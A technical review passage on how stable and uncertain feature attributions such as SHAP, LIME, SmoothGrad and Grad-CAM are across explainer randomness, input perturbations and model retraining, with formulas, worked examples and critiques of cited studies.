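In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran SHAP five times with the trained model and the applicant held fixed. Each run filled in the features SHAP treated as unknown from a fresh random sample of 100 training rows, called the background. For a transformer trained on Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, the top feature differed in 42.9% of pairs of runs. Results were much steadier on the smaller German Credit dataset, where the usual top feature came first in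 about 96% of runs. Hwang and colleagues could not control all of SHAP's internal randomness, so the background may not be the only cause of the differences.

The scores themselves moved very little. The distance between two lists of scores almost never exceeded the reference level Hwang and colleagues set, so an auditor who checked only that distance would have called the explanations stable. The ranks probably changed because several features had nearly equal scores, as in the example with 1.0 and 0.8.

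Whether this variation counts as sampling error depends on the stated target. If the target is SHAP computed against the whole training set, a random background adds sampling error, and a larger background reduces it. Hwang and colleagues also tried a background of 100 cluster centers chosen by K-Means, which greatly reduced the variation between runs but changed the target. For a decision tree, they compared the top three features from each type of background with those from the full background. In 89% of comparisons with K-Means and 6% with random backgrounds, the two sets differed by more than they would between slightly shuffled rankings.

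*Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) suggests more deterministic methods as one remedy for inconsistent attributions. The K-Means result is a reason for caution about this remedy, because an auditor who only reran the explanation would have preferred the version further from the target.

### What the available intervals cover

A 95% confidence interval should contain its target in 95% of repetitions. The percentage of repetitions in which it actually does is its coverage. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (2026), a review of statistical methods, advises anyone testing coverage to say whether the benchmark is a known truth or another estimate. It also warns that an average can hide poor coverage on some tasks, since coverage of 99% on nine tenths of tasks and 59% on the rest averages 95%.

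**Standard errors over reference inputs.** Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, show that SHAP against a set of reference inputs equals the average of SHAP against each reference alone. The spread of those single-reference scores therefore gives a standard error, just as the spread of gradients does for SmoothGrad. In a model of hourly bike rentals, 100 references gave the hour of the day a score of −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval was 0.0 to 5.1. (SHAP's official software at the time warned users who supplied more than 100 references.)

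These intervals cover the random choice of references and, in an extended version, the random sampling of feature orders. They do not cover the choice of distribution from which the references are drawn. In a model of personal income, capital gain received an attribution of −0.03 with references drawn from the real data, but −0.79 with references drawn uniformly from the whole possible range. No interval in that comparison was wider than ±0.012.

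The intervals also describe only the average score. In the bike model, the hour of the day had an average score of about 3 because its positive and negative scores canceled out, yet it had the largest score of the five features in over 60% of the single-reference comparisons.

Merrick and Taly report the width of the intervals in their case studies but don't check their coverage. I expect coverage to fall short in small samples. In the income model, nearly all of capital gain's attribution of −0.03 came from a cluster containing 4.4% of the references. About 10% of random samples of 50 references would include nothing from that cluster, and their intervals would probably sit near zero and exclude the correct value.

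The theory seems to work better in an example from *Shapley Values* (2025), which studies the other source of randomness, the sampling of feature subsets. With only 256 samples, the predicted standard errors for SHAP closely matched the observed spread.

In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) turn LIME and SHAP into Bayesian regressions called BayesLIME and BayesSHAP. They model the output for each perturbed copy z as φᵀz + ε, where φ holds the scores and ε is an error that can be larger for copies with less weight. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution for each score, centered on the ordinary LIME or SHAP score. A range containing 95% of the probability is called a credible interval.

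This also lets an auditor estimate how many more perturbations are necessary after a first batch of S:

G = 4s² / (π̄ · (W/1.96)²) − S

In this formula, s² is the weighted average squared error of the linear fit, π̄ is the average weight of a perturbed copy, and W has to be the distance from the score to one end of the interval. If s² = 0.02, π̄ = 0.5 and S = 200, an interval of ±0.02 needs about 1,340 more perturbations. For images of the handwritten digit 4, Slack and colleagues found that even their loosest target took between 200 and 5,000 perturbations, depending on the image. A fixed sample size therefore gives very different precision for different inputs.

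Slack and colleagues tested coverage by computing intervals from 100 perturbations and checking how often these contained the score that the same method gave with 10,000. Across the datasets, coverage was 91.4% to 97.2% for BayesLIME and 87.9% to 98.4% for BayesSHAP. They call both methods well calibrated, which is fair for BayesLIME but generous for BayesSHAP on tabular data, where its intervals missed the benchmark 10% to 12% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

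The benchmark's standard error is about a tenth of that of the scores under test, so it closely approximates the scores the method would give with unlimited samples. But matching the benchmark does not show that the scores describe the model correctly. An explainer that gives every feature 5 points would pass this test perfectly, with intervals of zero width.

The credible interval also does not measure how badly a linear model fits. Slack and colleagues measure this separately with ε, and show that as the number of perturbations grows, the interval's width shrinks to zero while ε converges to the linear model's bias. For example, LIME's scores for the lender's model used all sixteen possible combinations, so they had no sampling error, but they predict a loss of 13.3 points from removing both income and collateral when the true loss is 10.

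Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2022) object in *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers* that such intervals ignore how complicated the model's decision boundary is near the input. Their method, GPEC, assigns more uncertainty where the boundary bends sharply, even for a deterministic explainer such as the plain gradient. But the width of a GPEC interval, too, depends partly on parameters that the user has to set.

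To compute a bootstrap interval, an analyst recomputes a result many times on data resampled with replacement and usually reports the middle 95% of the results. The variation it covers depends on what the analyst resamples. Resampling SmoothGrad's noisy gradients gives about the same interval as the standard error formula. Merrick and Taly prefer the formula for SHAP because it takes less computation.

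In *Uncertainty in Additive Feature Attribution methods*, Madaan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023) compared the widths, but not the coverage, of intervals computed from repeated runs of the same explainer. These intervals capture only the variation between runs. On a diabetes dataset, plain and bootstrap-style intervals were both 0.005 wide for LIME and both about 0.004 wide for SHAP. The correlation between a feature's score and its uncertainty was only 0.13, so important features were no more certain than unimportant ones. On a synthetic dataset with 100 features, SHAP's interval was about 10⁴⁴ wide, which must be a numerical failure.

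*Beyond Local Inspection* (2026), a study of heart-recording classifiers, resampled patients' recordings instead. It measured how much of each attribution fell inside masks marking the relevant parts of a heartbeat, and computed intervals from 1,000 resamples. These intervals reflect the chance variation in which recordings were in the test set. They don't reflect the choice of where to put the mask edges, so the study moved the edges by up to 20 time steps and reported those results separately. I think this is the right way to present a setting that nobody can justify exactly.

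**Intervals for other targets.** Some recent confidence intervals describe something other than one deployed model's behavior. Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)*, construct intervals for a feature's average absolute or squared SHAP value over a population. Averaging the values from a fitted model gives a biased estimate, so they add correction terms. They prove that the intervals' coverage approaches the stated level as the sample grows. Their target is the true relationship between features and outcomes. If postcodes predict repayment, the postcode has positive importance even if a lender's model ignores it.

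*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) shows how far SHAP values could move if a few more cases with unknown features and outcomes reached a decision tree's leaves. It keeps the tree's structure fixed and lets the user pick the number of extra cases, so the result is a range of possible values without a confidence level. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) uses SHAP to select features, then fits a regression to the model's outputs and reports standard errors for the coefficients. These errors treat the selected features as fixed, so they don't account for the chance that another run would have selected different ones.

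### When the interval is narrow but the setting is arbitrary

Suppose an auditor draws 10,000 SmoothGrad samples for the rippled line at x = 0.063, where the sign of the estimate depends on the noise level. The estimate is 1.00 ± 0.07 with σ = 0.1 and −2.03 ± 0.04 with σ = 0.02.

The auditor may state that, averaged over Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the output rises by 1.00 ± 0.07 per unit of x. The auditor may not shorten this to "x raises the output", because small increases in x lower it. The auditor also may not report −2.03 to 1.00 as a 95% interval. The two noise levels are not a random sample from a population of noise levels, so that range has no probability attached to it.

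To make a claim that extends beyond one choice of settings, an auditor must fix a list of defensible settings before anyone sees the results. If a feature ranks first under all of them, allowing for sampling error, the auditor may report this along with the list. If the ranking changes, the auditor should report the change and the settings that produce it.

The audit question sometimes determines which comparison group to use. Merrick and Taly explained a model's rejection of a loan applicant. The applicant's debt-to-income ratio contributed 0.00 to the predicted risk when they compared the applicant with all applicants, and 0.03 when they compared the applicant with accepted applicants only. Both confidence intervals were narrower than ±0.001. A lender who must explain why this applicant was rejected when others were accepted has a good reason to use the accepted applicants.

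## How attributions change when the input changes slightly

Random seeds and settings can change an attribution even when the input stays the same. An auditor also needs to know whether a finding about one applicant holds for another with almost identical finances, or one about a photograph holds for a slightly noisier copy. Researchers test this by changing an input slightly, recomputing the attribution and measuring how much it changes.

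### Five measures of input stability

Let φ(x) be the list of scores for an input x, and let x′ be a nearby input. The instability measure of Yeh and colleagues, called maximum sensitivity, is then

max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖, over all x′ with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r

The local Lipschitz ratio, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola introduced in 2018, divides the change in the scores by the size of the perturbation:

max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖

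Both depend on the scale of the scores, so an explainer looks ten times as stable if someone divides all its scores by ten. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues therefore use the percentage change in each score. The version that divides this by the change in the model's output h, called relative output stability, is

max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(‖h(x) − h(x′)‖, ε)

where ε is a small constant that keeps the denominator above zero.

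The other two measures ignore the size of the scores. Spearman's rank correlation is the Pearson correlation between the features' ranks in the two lists. It ranges from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order. Top-k Jaccard overlap is |T ∩ T′| / |T ∪ T′|, where T and T′ are the sets of the k highest-scoring features in each list.

When the collateral of the lender's applicant falls from 1.05 to 0.95, SHAP's scores for income and collateral each fall from 5 to 4.75, while the plain gradient's 10 points move from income to collateral.

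| Measure, for this pair only | Plain gradient | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Change in scores (maximum sensitivity) | 14.1 | 0.35 |
| Local Lipschitz ratio | 141 | 3.5 |
| Relative output stability | undefined | undefined |
| Spearman rank correlation | −0.33 | 1 |
| Top-1 Jaccard overlap | 0 | 1 |

SHAP does better wherever there is a number, although the gradient was right to change.

The Lipschitz ratio also has no upper limit at a kink. If collateral falls from 1.001 to 0.999, the gradient's ratio is about 7,100, so the result depends on how close together the tested inputs are. Relative output stability is undefined here because the formula divides by each original score, and the postcode's score is 0. Rank correlation gives the thousands of unimportant pixels in an image as much weight as the few important ones. With top-k overlap, a highlight that moves by one pixel can count as a complete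 miss.

Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues used their measures to compare six attribution methods and a random control on tabular data about credit, bail and income. They took 100 people from each dataset and perturbed each person's data 50 times. No method was completely stable, but SmoothGrad was the most stable on average, by a margin of 12.7%, when they divided the change in attributions by the change in the model's activations or output. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (2020) provides theoretical support by proving that the upper bound on SmoothGrad's change is lower than the plain gradient's once the noise level is high enough. Because this proof compares worst-case bounds, it does not show that SmoothGrad is more stable on any particular image.

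### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, ran a much larger test on images, which they published in April. It covers:

- four attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and GradientSHAP, which approximates SHAP by averaging gradients at random points between a baseline and the input
- four classifiers: the convolutional networks ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and ConvNeXt-Tiny, and the transformer ViT-B/16
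- three datasets: 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, 10,000 small images from CIFAR-10 and up to 30,000 everyday scenes from COCO
- five perturbations: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel sideways shift, a 50% increase in brightness, Gaussian noise with σ = 0.15, and JPEG compression at quality 40

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar count a pair of images only if the classifier's top class is the same for both. Otherwise, they argue, the comparison would measure the model's sensitivity instead of the explanation's. Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues had already built this rule into their measures in 2022. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report the share of pairs that pass as the retention rate. For each pair that passes, they average structural similarity, rank correlation and top-100 Jaccard overlap into a composite score.

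| Method | Structural similarity, ImageNet | Rank correlation, ImageNet | Top-100 overlap, ImageNet | Composite, ImageNet | Composite, CIFAR-10 | Composite, COCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.314 | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.060 | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.037 | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.072 | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

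An overlap of 0.060 means that about 11 of the top 100 values are the same in both maps. The rank correlations are weaker than they look. For the composite, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar rescale each correlation ρ to (ρ + 1)/2, so a random order gets 0.5. The rank column in the table almost certainly holds these rescaled values, because the composites equal the average of the three columns before them. If so, the raw correlation is 0.93 for Grad-CAM, but only 0.21 for Integrated Gradients and 0.16 for LIME, whose ranking they call "comparatively preserved".

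The retention rates are harder to interpret because the averages by perturbation and by dataset disagree, though both should cover the same 60 combinations of classifier, dataset and perturbation. The averages by perturbation are 30.9% for rotation, 0.1% for the shift, 0.8% for brightness, 34.5% for noise and 1.0% for JPEG compression, or about 13% overall. The averages by dataset are 63.3% for ImageNet, 11.5% for CIFAR-10 and 28.9% for COCO, or about 35% overall.

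The supplement to *Feature Attribution Stability Suite* (2026) lists the rates for each classifier, which explain most of the gap. ImageNet's 63.3% averages only rotation and noise, and the average across all five perturbations is about 25%. The 30.9% for rotation can be reproduced only by counting ImageNet as zero, and the correct average is about 49%. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also write that the smallest retained set contained 553 pairs, but they report retention below 0.1% for many combinations, which would leave fewer than 40 of the 40,000 ImageNet photographs.

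A 20-pixel shift reportedly changed the predicted class of more than 99.9% of ImageNet photographs, which is also hard to believe. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar suggest that the black strip left at the edge caused this, but a fault in the code seems more likely. The strip covers 9% of the image, and a 15-degree rotation blackens about 10% at the corners, yet 36% to 68% of ImageNet predictions stayed the same after rotation. Developers also usually train these classifiers on random crops, which should make them tolerate shifts.

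That leaves rotation and noise as the only perturbations with enough pairs to compare methods. Averaging the supplement's composite scores over the four classifiers gives:

| Method | ImageNet, rotation | ImageNet, noise | CIFAR-10, rotation | CIFAR-10, noise | COCO, rotation | COCO, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.64 |
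| GradientSHAP | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| LIME | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |

Grad-CAM still ranks first and LIME last everywhere, so this ordering is the suite's most reliable result. The absolute scores are less reliable. The main paper reports an average of 0.332 for LIME on ImageNet, which is lower than all 20 scores supposedly being averaged.

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar also conclude that rotation disturbs attributions more than noise does, for all methods and datasets, but their supplement contradicts this for Integrated Gradients on CIFAR-10. The comparison is also unfair because they do not rotate the rotated image's map back before comparing it with the original image's map. A 15-degree rotation moves a point 60 pixels from the center by about 16 pixels, so even an explanation that followed the object perfectly would score lower. Grad-CAM's score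 probably drops less because, for convolutional networks, its map is an enlarged 7-by-7 grid with cells 32 pixels wide. Grad-CAM also scores highest under noise, which doesn't move the object, though its coarse grid may help there too by averaging out small changes.

The COCO results have a more basic problem. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each classifier's output layer with a new one for COCO's 80 categories, and say they did no training on any of the datasets. The new layer would therefore have kept its random starting weights, making the predicted categories arbitrary. Grad-CAM still scored 0.84 under noise, almost as high as on ImageNet, so a map can evidently be stable even when the prediction is meaningless.

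SmoothGrad is missing from the suite, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar leave it to future work.

### Variation between runs on the same input

LIME's last place is hard to interpret for two further reasons. First, LIME gives every pixel in a segment of the image the same score, and a typical segment here holds about 1,500 color values, so the top 100 depend on how the sorting code breaks ties. Second, LIME draws random samples, and Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar do not report how much its maps vary between runs on an unchanged image. When Bansal and colleagues changed only LIME's random seed, the structural similarity between maps was below 0.6 on ordinary classifiers.

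An auditor should therefore first measure how much an explanation varies on an unchanged input. Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, offer a way to do this for rankings. They run an explainer 50 times on the same input, estimate the distribution of each feature's score, and measure how far two features' distributions p and q are apart:

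d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q)

The distance between two distributions is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. An explanation is k-stable if k is the largest number of top features whose distributions are all at least a threshold distance apart. Conti and colleagues set this threshold at 0.9.

For two bell curves with the same standard deviation s, d reaches 0.9 when their centers are about 2.7s apart. In the earlier SmoothGrad example with true scores of 1.0 and 0.8, d is only 0.27 with 50 samples per run and reaches 0.9 with about 2,200. That is close to the 2,400 samples at which the gap equaled 1.96 standard errors, so separability is roughly equivalent to a significance test.

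Conti and colleagues tested 50 cases from each of four tabular datasets. When the model was a random forest, SHAP was at least as k-stable as LIME in every case on two of the datasets, in 96% of cases on the third and in 74% on the fourth. On those first two datasets, SHAP's scores were practically identical from run to run.

As they point out, k-stability does not measure faithfulness. An explainer that always gave the lender's four features 4, 3, 2 and 1 points would have high k-stability. A low value may also be correct. SHAP gives the lender's applicant exactly 5 points each for income and collateral, so no number of runs should establish a ranking between them.

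### Same decision or same output

The suite's rule about the predicted class leaves room for large changes in the model's confidence. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar acknowledge this, and chose the rule because it needs no threshold. Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue for a stricter comparison. They count an input x′ as similar to x only if

|F(x) − F(x′)| ≤ δ and ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ρ

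where F is the logit of the predicted class, meaning the classifier's raw score before it becomes a probability. Their measure of instability is the average change in the attribution over such inputs.

Suppose the lender approves everyone with at least 17.8 points. When the applicant's collateral falls from 1.05 to 0.95, the score drops from 18 to 17.5 and the decision changes. The class rule discards this pair even though the score barely changed, so it tends to exclude applicants near the cutoff, who have the most reason to contest a decision. It also keeps any pair with both scores above the cutoff, however far apart they are. A limit on how much the output can change handles both cases better.

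But a model can give two inputs the same output for different reasons. An applicant with income 1 and collateral 1.05 and another with income 1.05 and collateral 1 both score exactly 18, but income limits the first applicant's score and collateral limits the second's. This pair satisfies the rule of Kiourti and colleagues even with δ = 0, so the gradient's correct change is counted as instability.

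Kiourti and colleagues also don't really test near-identical outputs in their experiments. They set δ to 5, and a logit drop of 5 lowers a probability of 0.99 to 0.40 if the other logits stay the same. They deliberately chose a large value to include as many images as possible that keep the same class, so in practice their test is close to the class rule.

They do change how they find the neighbors. Random noise worked badly on their example image. Uniform noise of up to 0.05 per pixel changed the predicted class of about half the copies, and noise of up to 0.06 changed it for 85%. They instead train a small generative network for each image to produce similar ones, which takes between 46 seconds and 3 minutes. As printed, the network's training loss penalizes an image if its logit is less than δ below the original's, which is the opposite of what their definition requires.

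Kiourti and colleagues compared eight attribution methods on handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 and chest X-rays, using one well-trained and one poorly trained classifier for each dataset. Their measure ranked the methods in the same order for both classifiers. The order changed under an older sensitivity measure, which on CIFAR-10 ranked Integrated Gradients last for the well-trained classifier and fourth for the poorly trained one. Kiourti and colleagues take the constant order as a sign that their measure separates the attribution method's weaknesses from the model's. The order could also reflect the typical size of each method's scores, since they do not rescale the distances.

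SmoothGrad ranked second for robustness and last for fidelity, which is the correlation between the scores of removed features and the resulting drop in the output. This is the clearest evidence so far that making attributions more stable with SmoothGrad can reduce their faithfulness, although fidelity depends on the baseline that replaces the removed pixels.

*Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of systems that detect attacks on networks of connected devices, takes a middle position, accepting a perturbation only if the class stays the same and the confidence stays similar. To avoid inputs that could not occur, it perturbs only nine continuous traffic statistics, not yes-or-no features or counts. Its acceptance rule is probably the most sensible one for a credit model too, provided the auditor reports how many pairs it excludes and looks separately at applicants near the cutoff.

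### Guarantees for the attribution

All of these tests cover only some perturbations and may miss a worse one. A certificate proves that no perturbation up to a stated size can change the result.

*Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) proves a lower bound on how many top pixels the smoothed saliency maps of an image and its perturbed version share. For example, if no permitted perturbation can close the gap between the 80th and 120th highest scores, at least 80 of the top 100 pixels must stay in the top 100. If fewer stayed, more than 20 others would replace them, so at least one pixel from below 120th place would have to overtake one from the top 80. The bounds were unsatisfactory for SmoothGrad, so the paper introduces a sparsified version that keeps only the largest entries of each noisy gradient before averaging.

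Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify individual pixels, for any attribution method. They compute the attribution for many noisy copies of the image and record whether each pixel is in the top K%. If a pixel gets the same answer in more than a share τ of copies, that answer holds for every perturbation smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(τ)

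where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. Otherwise the method abstains. Since the method estimates the shares from samples, the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence. In a comparison of 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers, the best trade-offs between robustness, localization and faithfulness came from RISE, which covers random parts of the image, and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the output score backward through the network.

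The guaranteed radius R is small, at 0.10 for σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a color image, shifts each value by about a fifteenth of one brightness level out of 256. The certificate also applies to the smoothed top-K% map, so σ and K still have to be specified. Sarpong and Commey still list certified attribution as an open direction in 2026, which seems fair for the scores themselves and for changes as large as a rotation.

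### Guarantees for the prediction

Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), in *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, use "stable" in a different sense. They treat an explanation as a selection of features, such as the highest-scoring quarter of an image's patches, and call it stable if the model's prediction stays the same when more of the image is revealed. In one of their examples, a vision transformer that sees only the patches SHAP selected gives "goldfish" a probability of 96%. Adding one patch lowers this to 30% and makes "axolotl" the top class.

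Checking every possible addition is impossible for a large image, so Xue and colleagues change the model. Their multiplicative smoothing works like this:

1. Copy the input and keep each feature with probability λ, setting the rest to zero.
2. Run the original classifier on the masked copy.
3. Average the class probabilities over many random masks, and use the average as the new model's output.

Revealing one more feature affects only the masks that keep it, which are a share λ of the total, so no class probability can move by more than λ. If the top class has probability p₁ and the runner-up p₂, the prediction is certain to survive the addition of up to

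r = (p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

features. With probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 and λ = 1/8, r is 3.4, which guarantees three patches. Even a model with complete confidence can't get a guarantee beyond 1/(2λ), so λ has to be at most 1/2 to cover a single patch.

A smaller λ hides more of each input and so lowers accuracy, most of all for ResNet-50. The two transformers tested, one for images and one for text, lost less accuracy. Xue and colleagues also retrained the classifiers on masked inputs for every value of λ. The certificate therefore applies to the smoothed model rather than the original, and is useful in an audit only if the company deploys the smoothed model. It also does not certify that the attribution stays the same, and an explanation that selects every feature is trivially stable.

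Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid changing the model by asking for less. Their stability rate is the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. An auditor estimates it by trying N random additions on the original model. The estimate is within ε of the true rate with probability at least 1 − δ if

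N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

With 150 runs, the error is at most 0.1 with 90% confidence, regardless of the number of features. If the additions leave the prediction unchanged in all of 59 runs, we can conclude with 95% confidence that at most 5% of additions would change it.

Jin and colleagues found that LIME and SHAP had higher stability rates than gradient-based methods on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, but the methods hardly differed on text. In the Feature Attribution Stability Suite, however, LIME was the least stable method, so the ranking depends on the kind of stability measured. Jin and colleagues also found that mild smoothing, with λ of at least 0.5, often improved the stability rate with little loss of accuracy.

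Random additions are a weak test for an auditor who suspects one particular feature. Jin and colleagues divide each photograph into 196 patches and select 49, which leaves 147 to add. If adding one of these always changed the prediction, the stability rate would still be 98.6%, because only 1.4% of the possible additions of up to two patches include it. A test of 59 random additions would miss the patch about 45% of the time. Adding each patch on its own would certainly find it in 147 runs.

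## How attributions change when the model is retrained

The previous tests changed the input and kept the model fixed. But companies retrain their models, and even a second run on the same data produces a different model, because training usually starts from random weights and goes through the examples in random order.

### Two models with the same accuracy

Suppose the correct prediction is 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂, where both features have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.98. Two training runs produce these models:

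A = 0.6x₁ + 0.4x₂

B = 0.4x₁ + 0.6x₂

Each model's error is 0.1 times the difference between the features. Because the features are nearly equal, this error has a standard deviation of only 0.02, compared with about 1 for the predictions. The two models are equally accurate and almost perfect. With uncorrelated features, the errors would be seven times larger, so training would be more likely to rule out both models. Researchers call the existence of many different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect.

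The gradient ranks x₁ first in A and x₂ first in B, which reflects a real difference between the models. If x₁ rises by 1 and x₂ stays the same, A's output rises by 0.6 and B's by 0.4. An explainer that gave both models the same scores would be wrong about at least one of them. The difference would be noise if rerunning the explainer on A alone also changed the scores.

An auditor can separate variation caused by the explainer from variation caused by retraining by first holding the model fixed and then holding the explainer's settings fixed, as Hwang and colleagues do. Caraker and colleagues ran a similar control on neural networks that classify tumors from 30 measurements. They call a pair of measurements unstable if their order of importance flips more than 10% of the time. When they reran SHAP on one network with different background samples, 11% of the 435 pairs were unstable, and using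 larger background samples reduced this to 4%. Across 20 retrained networks, 87% were unstable. Most of the variation therefore came from real differences between the networks.

An auditor of one deployed model needs only that model's attribution scores and their sampling error, and can ignore the other models that training might have produced. An auditor of a training process, such as a lender's procedure for refitting its model every quarter, has to retrain several times and report how much the scores vary. A scientist who uses a model to learn which features predict an outcome also has to consider the choice of architecture, which can affect the answer.

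### Thirty networks and one photograph

Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, were mainly concerned with the scientist's problem. They trained 30 copies of the ResNet18 classifier on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes. The copies differed only in their initial weights and the random choices made during training, and all had a validation accuracy between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each photograph, Woerl and colleagues computed a signal-to-noise ratio:

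r = ‖average map‖ / ‖standard deviation across networks‖

If each network's map deviates independently from the average map, any two maps have a cosine similarity of about r²/(1 + r²). A similarity of 1 means the same pattern, and 0 means unrelated patterns. The last column below gives this estimate for each published ratio r.

| Method | Signal-to-noise ratio | Implied similarity of two maps |
|---|---|---|
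| Plain gradient | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.33 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| LIME | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.85 |

Grad-CAM's lead is probably exaggerated. Its maps normally have no negative values, so even unrelated maps have a positive average, and that average counts as signal. Maps filled with random numbers between 0 and 1 would have a ratio of about 1.7. But Woerl and colleagues also compared the methods by structural similarity on four photographs and got a similar ranking, so the lead is probably not just an artifact.

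SHAP's ranking last isn't necessarily a fault. Woerl and colleagues suggest that the more closely a method tracks the features a particular network uses, the more it would vary between networks. They also treat every method as deterministic, so the ratios for SHAP and LIME probably include some sampling error.

Despite the paper's title, initialization seems to be the smaller cause of the variation. When every network started from the same weights, the plain gradient's ratio rose only from 0.69 to 0.83, so most of the variation remained. The ratio was higher in wider networks and lower in deeper ones. Simple networks without nonlinear layers did best by far, perhaps because a one-layer linear classifier has no separate local optima for training to reach.

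Woerl and colleagues recommend averaging the maps of many networks, which raises the ratio in proportion to the square root of the number of networks. Averaging over 30 networks raises it from 0.59 to about 3.2. This is useful to the scientist, but the average, like the one NoiseGrad produces, describes a collection of models that nobody deployed.

### What a larger noise level buys

SmoothGrad takes much less compute because it needs only one network. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (Ye and Farnia, 2025) studies whether it also makes saliency maps from separately trained networks more similar.

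Let S and S′ be training sets of n examples that differ in a single example. Let d(S) be the distance between the map from a network trained on S and the average map over all possible training sets. The stability error is then

max E[d(S) − d(S′)], over all S, S′ and labeled inputs

where E averages over the randomness of training. Two maps could be equally far from the average in opposite directions and have an error of zero. The proof avoids this problem by bounding the distance between the two maps themselves.

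For the plain gradient, the bound is proportional to 1/(n − 1), so it shrinks with more training data. This fits earlier work by Poiret and colleagues, which *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) cites for the finding that explanations tend to become more stable as the training set grows. For SmoothGrad, Ye and Farnia multiply the bound by

(K/σ)^(1/(βc + 1))

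Here K depends on the size of the network's weights, β limits how fast the gradient of the training loss can change, and c sets the size of the training steps. As σ grows, the bound falls toward zero.

In their introduction, Ye and Farnia describe the improvement as a factor of 1/σ, but the theorem is weaker because of the exponent. Doubling σ lowers the bound by 29% if βc = 1 and by only 7% if βc = 9, instead of by 50%. The theorem also requires either smooth activation functions or training that adds noise to the weights, so it doesn't cover ReLU networks trained without that noise.

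The drawback of smoothing is fidelity error, which Ye and Farnia define as the expected distance between the smoothed map and the same network's unsmoothed map. They prove that this error is at most Λσ√m, where m is the number of input values and Λ depends on the weights. The bound rises in proportion to σ, but the actual error doesn't have to. For a linear model, the error is zero at every σ because SmoothGrad equals the gradient.

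A trade-off appears when models differ in their fine detail. Suppose two training runs learn the same straight line with opposite ripples, f₁ = x + 0.1 sin(50x) and f₂ = x − 0.1 sin(50x). At x = 0, their SmoothGrad scores are:

| σ | f₁ | f₂ | Gap between the models | Distance from each model's own gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 6 | −4 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 4.03 | −2.03 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
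| 0.05 | 1.22 | 0.78 | 0.4 | 4.8 |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.0 | 5.0 |

The scores converge because blurring removes the ripples, which are the only difference between the models. A larger σ brings the scores together by moving each one away from its own model's gradient. At σ = 0.1 the scores are identical, yet when x rises from 0 to 0.01, f₁ rises by 0.058 and f₂ falls by 0.038. A score of 1 is still correct for the average slope over the wider neighborhood, so low fidelity to the gradient does not make an attribution false. However, the attribution cannot show how its model differs from other retrained versions at small scales.

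Ye and Farnia trained two ResNet50 networks on separate sets of 500,000 ImageNet photographs, because retraining a network for every changed example would have taken too much computation. They also compared published networks with different training recipes or architectures. To smooth the attribution maps, they set the noise level σ to 15% of the pixel range and drew 100 samples. The table gives the structural similarity of the two networks' maps and the Jaccard overlap of their top 500 pixels, before and after smoothing.

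| What differed | Method | Similarity, plain | Similarity, smoothed | Overlap, plain | Overlap, smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | Gradient | 0.163 | 0.227 | 0.061 | 0.122 |
| Training images | Integrated Gradients | 0.270 | 0.326 | 0.085 | 0.163 |
| Training images | Grad-CAM | 0.872 | 0.846 | 0.110 | 0.158 |
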